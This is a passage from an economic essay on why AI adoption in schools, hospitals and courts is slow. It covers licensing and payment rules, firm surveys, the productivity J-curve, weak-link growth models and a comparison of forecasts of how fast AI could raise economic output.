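| FDA authorization of devices | Selling software that reads scans or diagnoses disease before the FDA has reviewed it | Note-taking, billing and scheduling; most advice whose reasoning a doctor can check |
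| Medicare and insurers' payment | Nothing outright, but few AI tools earn a separate fee | Tools that cut a hospital's own costs |
| Medical licensing | Diagnosing or prescribing with no licensed person in charge | Advice to a doctor |
| Illinois and Nevada laws of 2025 on mental health | Therapy by AI | Scheduling, notes and other support for a therapist |
| Teacher licensing | A public school class with no licensed teacher | Planning, worksheets and tutoring software |
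| Pupil and patient privacy laws | Putting identifiable records into an unapproved tool | Work that contains no personal records |
| Court policies | Delegating a decision; entering confidential material in public chatbots | Research and summaries that a person checks |

Payment matters more than the table suggests. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for uses of AI devices. The FDA had authorized more than 500 by then, but only two kinds, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. The claims understate use because hospitals can use a device without billing for it. But a company whose customers can't bill for its product must show that it saves them money. AI scribes and billing software can show this most easily, and they have spread fastest.

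Some rules have already loosened. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors, and Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs. States that compete for such companies may move faster than Medicare did with telehealth. States can also tighten their rules, as Illinois did, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

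Unbound Academy planned an online charter school in which software would teach the core subjects in about two hours a day, with adults acting as guides. Arizona approved it in December 2024, and Pennsylvania rejected it the next month. Few school systems have asked for permission to teach without teachers, so most will not face this decision soon.

These rules explain little of the shallow use so far. Many teachers don't use AI to plan lessons, many judges don't use it to summarize briefs and many doctors don't ask it for a second opinion, though no law stops them. As AI becomes able to do whole jobs, the rules will limit its use more. A system that diagnoses better than a doctor would be most useful where no doctor is available, but licensing forbids that use.

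### What firms do differently

Private firms have fewer such rules, but their use of AI is also uneven. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, combined two waves of an official British survey in which managers answered 23 questions about how their firms set targets, solved problems, and trained and promoted staff. The answers give each firm a score from 0 to 1. After adjusting for size, industry, age, region and productivity, firms that scored 0.1 higher in 2020 were about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to be using AI in 2023.

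The link between good management and adoption was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robots, specialized software or specialized equipment. This is some evidence against the view that AI will avoid the organizational problems of earlier tools because it needs only a browser. But early adopters of any technology tend to be well managed, and AI was at a much earlier stage. In 2023 only 8.6 percent of the study's 7,525 firms used AI in their processes, against 75 percent for cloud computing, and half said AI did not apply to their business. By 2025, in another official survey, 24 percent of the smallest firms and 44 percent of the largest used it. The study leaves out the public sector, but its result agrees with what Dranove and colleagues found in hospitals, where skilled people nearby complemented the technology.

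*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, rather than surveys. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. In firms that had joined by June 2025 it grew about fourfold, so roughly half the growth came from existing customers using it more. American public companies that bought it were larger and spent more on research than those that did not. Six months after joining, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and people used it mostly for writing, communication and pulling information together.

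The team included OpenAI employees and paid contractors, and the records cover one product from one company. Longer answers also add to the amount of text even when the work stays the same. Still, the records show a weakness of the surveys, because a survey of whether people use AI would find almost no change in a firm whose use had quadrupled. Teachers' use may have grown similarly despite the plateau, since a teacher who goes from making one worksheet a month with AI to making a full week of lesson plans gives the same answer both times.

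Earlier investment helped some firms adopt AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used American job advertisements to test whether remote work during the pandemic had prepared firms for AI. Firms had to offer more remote work when their local competitors for staff offered it, a pressure that had little to do with AI. Schubert estimates that a 10 percentage point increase in the remote share of hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in 2023 and 2024. Remote work had pushed firms to put data online and hire technical staff and managers, which they later needed for AI. On this evidence, the devices that schools bought with emergency aid and the video systems that courts installed may make AI easier to adopt, even though most remote lessons and trials ended.

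### Unofficial use

Schubert's measure is designed to capture official adoption, so it misses employees who experiment on their own. There is a lot of such use in schools, hospitals and courts. PACE, a research center on education policy in California, found that individuals' use of AI often ran ahead of district policy and support. In a survey that the publisher Wolters Kluwer ran in late 2025, nearly a fifth of American health workers admitted to using AI tools that their employer had not approved, which is probably an undercount, and about 40 percent had come across such tools at work.

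Nobody could show an unofficial film at school, because the school owned the projector. Home computers allowed some unofficial use, as among the Silicon Valley teachers Cuban studied. Nearly everyone with a phone can now use AI unofficially, at little or no cost.

Unofficial use weakens some of the old obstacles. An employee needs no budget, committee or timetable change, so organizational inertia can't limit use as it did with television. But unofficial use can change only the part of the work that one person controls, as with the Copilot that researchers gave to scattered office workers. A hospital also can't check AI-written notes for errors if it doesn't know which ones they are. Employees may prefer to keep their use unofficial because they keep the time they save, so like the cutters in Sialkot, they have a reason not to tell their employer how useful a tool is.

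## Economic models: from slow institutions to the growth of the whole economy

Schools, hospitals and courts make up only part of the economy, so output could grow quickly even while they change slowly. The speed of that growth depends on how well people can do without more of what these institutions provide, and on whether the statistics would record AI's effects promptly.

### The productivity J-curve

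In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson started from an accounting rule. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of national output. When the firm pays its own staff to redesign their work or learn a new tool, accountants usually treat the wages as an ordinary expense. The firm has built something that will be useful for years, but measured output leaves it out. Roughly:

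measured productivity growth = true productivity growth − (unmeasured investment as a share of output × its growth rate) + (unmeasured capital's share of income × its growth rate)

Suppose an office of 100 workers produces 100 units a year. For two years it assigns five of them to redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops 5 percent, although the office is producing as much as before if the redesign is counted as output. The five then return to their jobs, and the redesign has made everyone 10 percent more productive. Output rises to 110, and measured productivity is now 16 percent above its low point. The statistics omit the 10 units invested in the redesign, and all of the later gain appears as productivity growth, although part of it is the return on that investment.

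*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level when they counted the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted industrial AI had production disruptions at first and improvements later. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that growth was also lower after the arrival of electricity and of computing than in the preceding decades.

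Official productivity figures for the AI period are still weak. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder grew only 0.2 percent over the year. That could be the bottom of a J-curve, or AI could have had little effect by then. Forecasters can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing number, much as RAND excused its forecast for electronic records. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to measure how much firms are spending on redesign and training.

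The J-curve cannot keep a fast takeoff out of the output statistics. If true output doubled while measured output stayed flat, firms' unrecorded investment in redesign would have to equal the economy's entire measured output.

Another measurement problem is that American statisticians value most of what public schools and courts produce at what it costs to produce. A school that taught twice as much with the same staff would not raise measured output, and a court that did the same work with fewer clerks would appear to produce less. A takeoff that depended on better public services would therefore be hard to see in the growth figures used to define it.

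### Weak links

A weak link is a part of production that improves slowly and limits the whole because the other parts cannot replace it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) used the idea to show how bottlenecks could hold back growth under AI, but found that growth could still explode if machines took over all production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, added historical data and simulations.

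The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, if medical care becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to other goods, people cut their use of it relative to those goods by about 5 percent. When the elasticity is below 1, a sector that becomes relatively more expensive accounts for a growing share of total spending.

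Take an economy with a slow sector, which gets a share s of spending today, and a fast sector that includes everything else. Let H be the slow sector's output, G the fast sector's and Y the total, each measured as a multiple of its present level. At an elasticity of 0.5:

1/Y = s/H + (1 − s)/G

If H stays at 1 while G grows without limit, the last term vanishes and Y approaches 1/s. If a quarter of spending goes to a sector that never improves, total output can rise at most fourfold, or two doublings.

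If a quarter of the economy is stuck, output doubles when the rest has tripled, but it reaches 3.5 times its present level only when the rest has grown 21-fold. Output never quite reaches four times its present level, however much the rest grows. The stuck sector also becomes very expensive, taking half of all spending when output has doubled and seven eighths when it has grown 3.5-fold. The economist William Baumol described this tendency in the 1960s, and economists call it the cost disease.

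Doubling output is harder once these price changes are counted. If a fifth of output cannot grow, the rest has to grow 167 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compared with 125 percent at constant prices, because additional cars and software are worth less to people who cannot get more medical care.

### How much of the economy is stuck

Americans spend roughly 18 percent of national output on health care, about 6 percent on schools and universities, and between 1 and 2 percent on lawyers and courts, which adds up to about a quarter. Not all of that spending is in areas slow to adopt technology, since health spending includes drugs, equipment and much billing work that software can do. Other sectors may also be slow. In January 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen estimated that about half of the American economy is "perpetually sluggish", counting government, nonprofits, higher education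 and much of health care, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AI Won't Move the GDP Needle as Fast as Hoped* (2026).

For any elasticity σ below 1, the limit on output is (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)) if nobody changes jobs. But if AI takes over all the other work, the people who used to do it could move into the slow sector. If they all do, and the sector's share of workers initially equals its share of spending, the sector's output is multiplied by 1/s and the limit becomes (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)). The table shows how high output could rise, as a multiple of its present level.

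| Share of spending that is stuck | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.75, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 2.4 | 8 | 512 | 19 | 64 |
| One quarter | 1.8 | 4 | 64 | 7 | 16 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 2.7 | 4 |

If a quarter of the economy does not improve and no workers change sectors, output can double only if the elasticity of substitution is above one third. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, check values from 0.1 to 0.5, and mention a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labor. Such estimates come from periods when relative prices changed modestly, and nobody has seen what people would do if most goods became almost free while schools and hospitals did not improve.

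Institutions also affect the elasticity of substitution. If the law lets parents replace school with an AI tutor, software becomes a closer substitute for schooling. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe, advice from software cannot replace a visit, however cheap it gets. A law that protects a profession therefore affects growth more than one would expect from the profession's share of spending.

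Moving workers raises the limit a great deal, but slowly. An American doctor usually trains for at least 11 years after high school. Schools could absorb teaching assistants sooner, and nurses with good diagnostic software could take over some of a doctor's work, but hardly any of this would happen within the year in which output doubles in a fast takeoff.

### Simulations of growth

The same formula gives surprisingly small gains from automating particular kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software infinitely productive would raise American output by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up about 2 percent of output. Cognitive labor earns about a third of output, and automating all of it would raise output by 18 or 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects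 of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the 19 percent figure to argue that AI's effect on growth will look modest for years. That conclusion follows only if the elasticity is low and the remaining two thirds of the economy gains nothing from AI.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. Across American business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they performed. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If it overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1.

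In one simulation, automation continues at the pace typical of business since 1950, and growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the recent US rate, and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

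Even a few tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples of work that machines may not do for decades. If 5 percent of tasks could never be automated, making the other 95 percent infinitely productive would multiply output by about 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

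The simulated firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. Like the farmers in the frictionless tractor model, they have no habits to change, staff to retrain or regulators to satisfy. Weak links cause all the slowness in these simulations, and slow institutions would add to it. But the automation rates come from history, so they already include some past delays.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the model on three points. It assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas companies would aim research at whatever was holding them back. It doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own improvement. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment much faster than the human population. Coey concedes that suggesting changes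 is much easier than building a better model.

The first of these criticisms is the most relevant to slow institutions. If schools and hospitals become the main limit on growth and take half of all spending, the reward for improving them becomes enormous. But some of the limits are set by law, and research does not remove those.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest case Jones had presented. In the March 2026 draft that case is nearer 10 percent, and the title page lists the numbers as subject to change. Jones accepts that the gains could be large over a generation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and might then exceed 5 percent a year. Jones has been on leave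 from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, but finished the article before the company made contact, according to the published version.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast, without using a growth model, that AI's impact will take decades. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products from them, and the spread of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and making a product reliable can take many rounds of use and correction.

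Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Mistakes in hospitals and courts can also do serious harm. Learning about people also often requires experiments on them, from drug trials to economic policy, and they think society should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

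They expect people to move into supervising AI and specifying what it should do, as factory workers moved from manual work to running machines. What counts as valuable work would change along the way, so there would be no particular moment when AI took over a large part of the economy.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that machines took over muscle work while people moved to brain work, and asks what people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is supervision. That answer is strongest where the law requires a responsible person, and weaker in a warehouse or a software company, where customers care only about the result.

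Cowen also expects AI to spread slowly, but for different reasons. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast regulators approve them. Cowen adds that some work is only as good as its worst performer, and in a team of people and very capable AI, the worst performers will be the people. Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (Marginal Revolution, *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). Cowen notes that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year through electricity, cars and computers, and guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to that rate.

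Over thirty years, half a point a year would make the country about 16 percent richer than it would otherwise be. But a stagnant half of the economy can't alone explain a figure that low. If half the economy gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow only one percentage point faster to add half a point to the total. Suppose instead that AI made the other half grow 15 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, total growth would be 7 percent in the first year and fall below 3 percent after ten, as the stagnant half took up a growing share of the economy. Cowen's figure therefore also requires people to hold AI back in software, manufacturing and biotechnology.

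In 2023 Cowen guessed a quarter to half a point, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). His guess was still half a point in June 2026, according to New Savanna (2026). AI improved greatly in between. An economist who thinks institutions set the pace has no reason to change the forecast when models improve, but then it is hard to say what evidence about AI would count against the forecast.

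### An AI that works like a new employee

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in December 2025 that slow diffusion was a "cope", an excuse for models that were not yet good enough. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, Patel wrote that if AI really worked like a person, it would spread very quickly, because it would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read all of the firm's messages and documents within minutes and pick up the skills of the firm's other AI workers, as Patel adds in the podcast version. Hiring it would also be less risky, since a firm that had seen one copy perform well would know what to expect from the next.

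Patel cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy right away, without decades of co-invention. An AI that could do everything they do, he argues, should be able to join it just as quickly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that AI's economic effects could be small for years and then arrive suddenly. Firms must put a lot of effort into making a weak AI tool useful. By the time they finish, a much better AI that behaves like a remote colleague may be available, which they can use without most of that work.

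Both arguments imply that β, the AT&T model's term for the gain from doing all of a company's tasks the same way, would matter little. AT&T had to change its directories, billing and customers' habits to use a machine that could not hold a conversation. An AI that answers email and joins calls fits the organization as it is. It could also do much of the co-invention that hospitals had to do themselves, such as redesigning record screens for each kind of doctor.

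One reply is that firms gained little from electric motors while they kept their old layouts, and adding AI to existing jobs might likewise speed up its use without changing practice. This reply is weaker for AI, because electric motors replaced one source of power with another while AI adds workers. A firm with ten times as many competent staff could produce much more even with its old organization.

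A better reply is that an AI colleague cannot settle conflicts between people. Cutters in Sialkot resisted a leather-saving die because it reduced their pay, and better software would not have changed that. Managers would have to redesign pay and give up some authority. But an AI adviser could tell the owner exactly what to do, and the owners in Sialkot did not know that pay was the problem.

There is also a "bottlenecking effect". Ex Ante's *The Beautiful Bottleneck* describes a chain of physiotherapy clinics that uses ChatGPT to write its advertisements. The clinics let the copywriter go but still need an assistant to coordinate the marketing. The assistant becomes the next bottleneck, and so on until only the physiotherapists are left. The economist Matt Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. If AI could do every job except the treatment itself, the need for hands-on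 treatment would still limit the number of patients, but the physiotherapists could spend the whole day treating people.

### Licenses and liability

Byrnes's immigrants are a poor example for medicine and law, where diffusion depends on licensing as well as ability. Even a highly skilled surgeon who moves to the United States must usually pass American exams and repeat years of supervised training before operating. Foreign lawyers generally have to pass a state's bar exam.

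AI is also in a worse legal position than the immigrant, who can eventually get a license, take responsibility for a patient and be sued. Under current law AI cannot hold a license or pay damages, so a hospital, a doctor or the company that made it has to answer for its mistakes. The company could accept that liability and insure against it, as drug makers do. If AI made fewer mistakes than doctors, the insurance should eventually be cheap, but insurers would want years of claims data before they lowered their prices.

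A required human signature limits output less than it first appears. If AI cuts the 20 minutes a doctor spends on each patient to a 2-minute check, the doctor can see ten times as many patients without any change in licensing law. Fear of lawsuits lengthens the check, and competition shortens it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who have to review every decision will either approve decisions without properly checking them or lose business to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits and monitoring, with a person stepping in when something looks wrong. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals already does this in part, since doctors check only the early renewals.

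Courts are different because a judge's authority comes from legal procedure. Narayanan, in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. Patients mostly go to doctors for their competence, so good evidence may eventually persuade legislators to let AI treat people. A criminal sentence is valid because a lawfully appointed judge imposed it after a hearing, and a more accurate machine would not change that. AI could still prepare everything that comes before the decision.

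Laws can change quickly when enough people want them to, as telehealth laws did in March 2020. Patients who know that a better diagnosis is available on their phones may press harder for change than they did for telehealth. California's rule on sound recording lasted decades partly because the people it harmed had little political power.

### New organizations in place of old ones

AI firms could also replace slow organizations instead of waiting for them to change. In a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms, Patel argued that their main advantage would be the ability to copy and merge their AI workers and add as many as they needed. Copies of one unusually good manager could run a thousand offices instead of just one.

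New firms mattered in the computing era too, but they took twenty years to reach about two fifths of American payroll employment. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI can help with founding one. These are mostly applications and registrations, and Esposito and Zhang find no clear effect yet on jobs at new or existing employers. Both worked partly or wholly for micro1, an AI company, when they wrote the paper.

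New organizations can enter private tutoring, telehealth and arbitration fairly easily, but not public schooling, hospital care or the courts. Patients and parents also have to choose the new organizations, and parents need childcare as well as teaching.

### Growth without schools, hospitals or courts

AI research can proceed without teachers, patients or judges. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, and others have studied whether AI research could speed itself up. If AI does the research, better software has the same effect as more researchers. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even with a fixed number of chips. Progress slows down again if efficiency less than doubles.

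*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

AI companies' own use of AI is strong evidence that some organizations can absorb it very quickly, since schools took decades to make similar use of computers. But these companies are an unusually favorable case, because their staff understand the tool, their results are easy to measure, they keep the gains, and no license protects the old way of working.

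The next step is from software to industry, where AI would design factories, run robots and build more chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that AI infrastructure had accounted for most of American economic growth by the end of 2025. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports the investment economist's estimate that AI is on track to make up more than half of American net investment by 2028. These figures show how much is being spent on AI, not how much AI produces. They may also overstate the effect on American output, because many of the chips are imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output.

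An industrial boom would still depend on some slow institutions. Data centers and power lines need permits, neighbors can sue, and local governments decide what to allow on their land. But countries compete, so a company that can't build in one place may build in another.

How far a boom outside the slow sectors could raise total output depends on the elasticity in the table above. At an elasticity of 0.5, with a quarter of the economy stuck, the rest would have to triple within a year for total output to double. That could be a fast takeoff, but output could not double again until schools, hospitals and courts improved or took on many more people. At an elasticity of 0.3, even the first doubling would require those changes.

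In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle observes that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more productive it will make people, and few examine what the extra output will be for. Building factories that build more factories counts as growth for a while. Eventually people have to want what the factories make, and much of what richer people want is better health and education for their children.

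### Forecasts and what they assume

In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collected predictions of very fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, although they expect AI itself to improve explosively. They think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. The table compares their forecast with others.

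| Forecast | Growth a year | Years to double output | What it assumes about diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | About 2.5 percent | 28 | Half the economy barely responds, and people slow AI down in the rest |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 percent | 14 to 18 | Long and variable delays between better AI and more output |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | About 10 percent by 2040 | 7 to 8 | No delay once a machine is cheaper, but weak links remain |
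| Anthropic, "extreme" scenario | 15.4 percent | 5 | AI displaces enough workers to raise unemployment to 12 percent |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent or more | Under 3 | AI workers need little integration |

None of these forecasts is a fast takeoff. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario falls short of the 19 percent annual growth that doubles output in four years, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two or three doublings over the decade would need only 15 to 23 percent.

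On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The forecast covers ability, and Patel gives no figure for output. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but expects rapid progress in AI research to give it more general abilities. Together with the earlier argument about diffusion, the forecast implies that AI would spread through the economy soon after 2030. A skeptic about institutions could accept the forecast and still expect hospitals to take another twenty years to adopt AI.

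Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, explains that they mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving its own software with a fixed supply of chips and data. Slow adoption by schools or hospitals has little to do with their disagreement.

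In a 2025 discussion titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On that view, many sectors have to change together, but this could still happen within fifteen years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Surveys of experts have given much later dates. In a survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. This gap of about seventy years probably arises because people give later dates when asked about whole occupations than about tasks. Sarma and colleagues instead explain that full automation also requires deployment, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore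 adoption. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the recent progress.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, whose median forecast was that generative AI would assist about 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. If that share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the forecast implies a growth rate of about 0.27 a year, and going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 16 years. American hospitals were adopting computer records at almost exactly that pace before the government began paying them to adopt faster.
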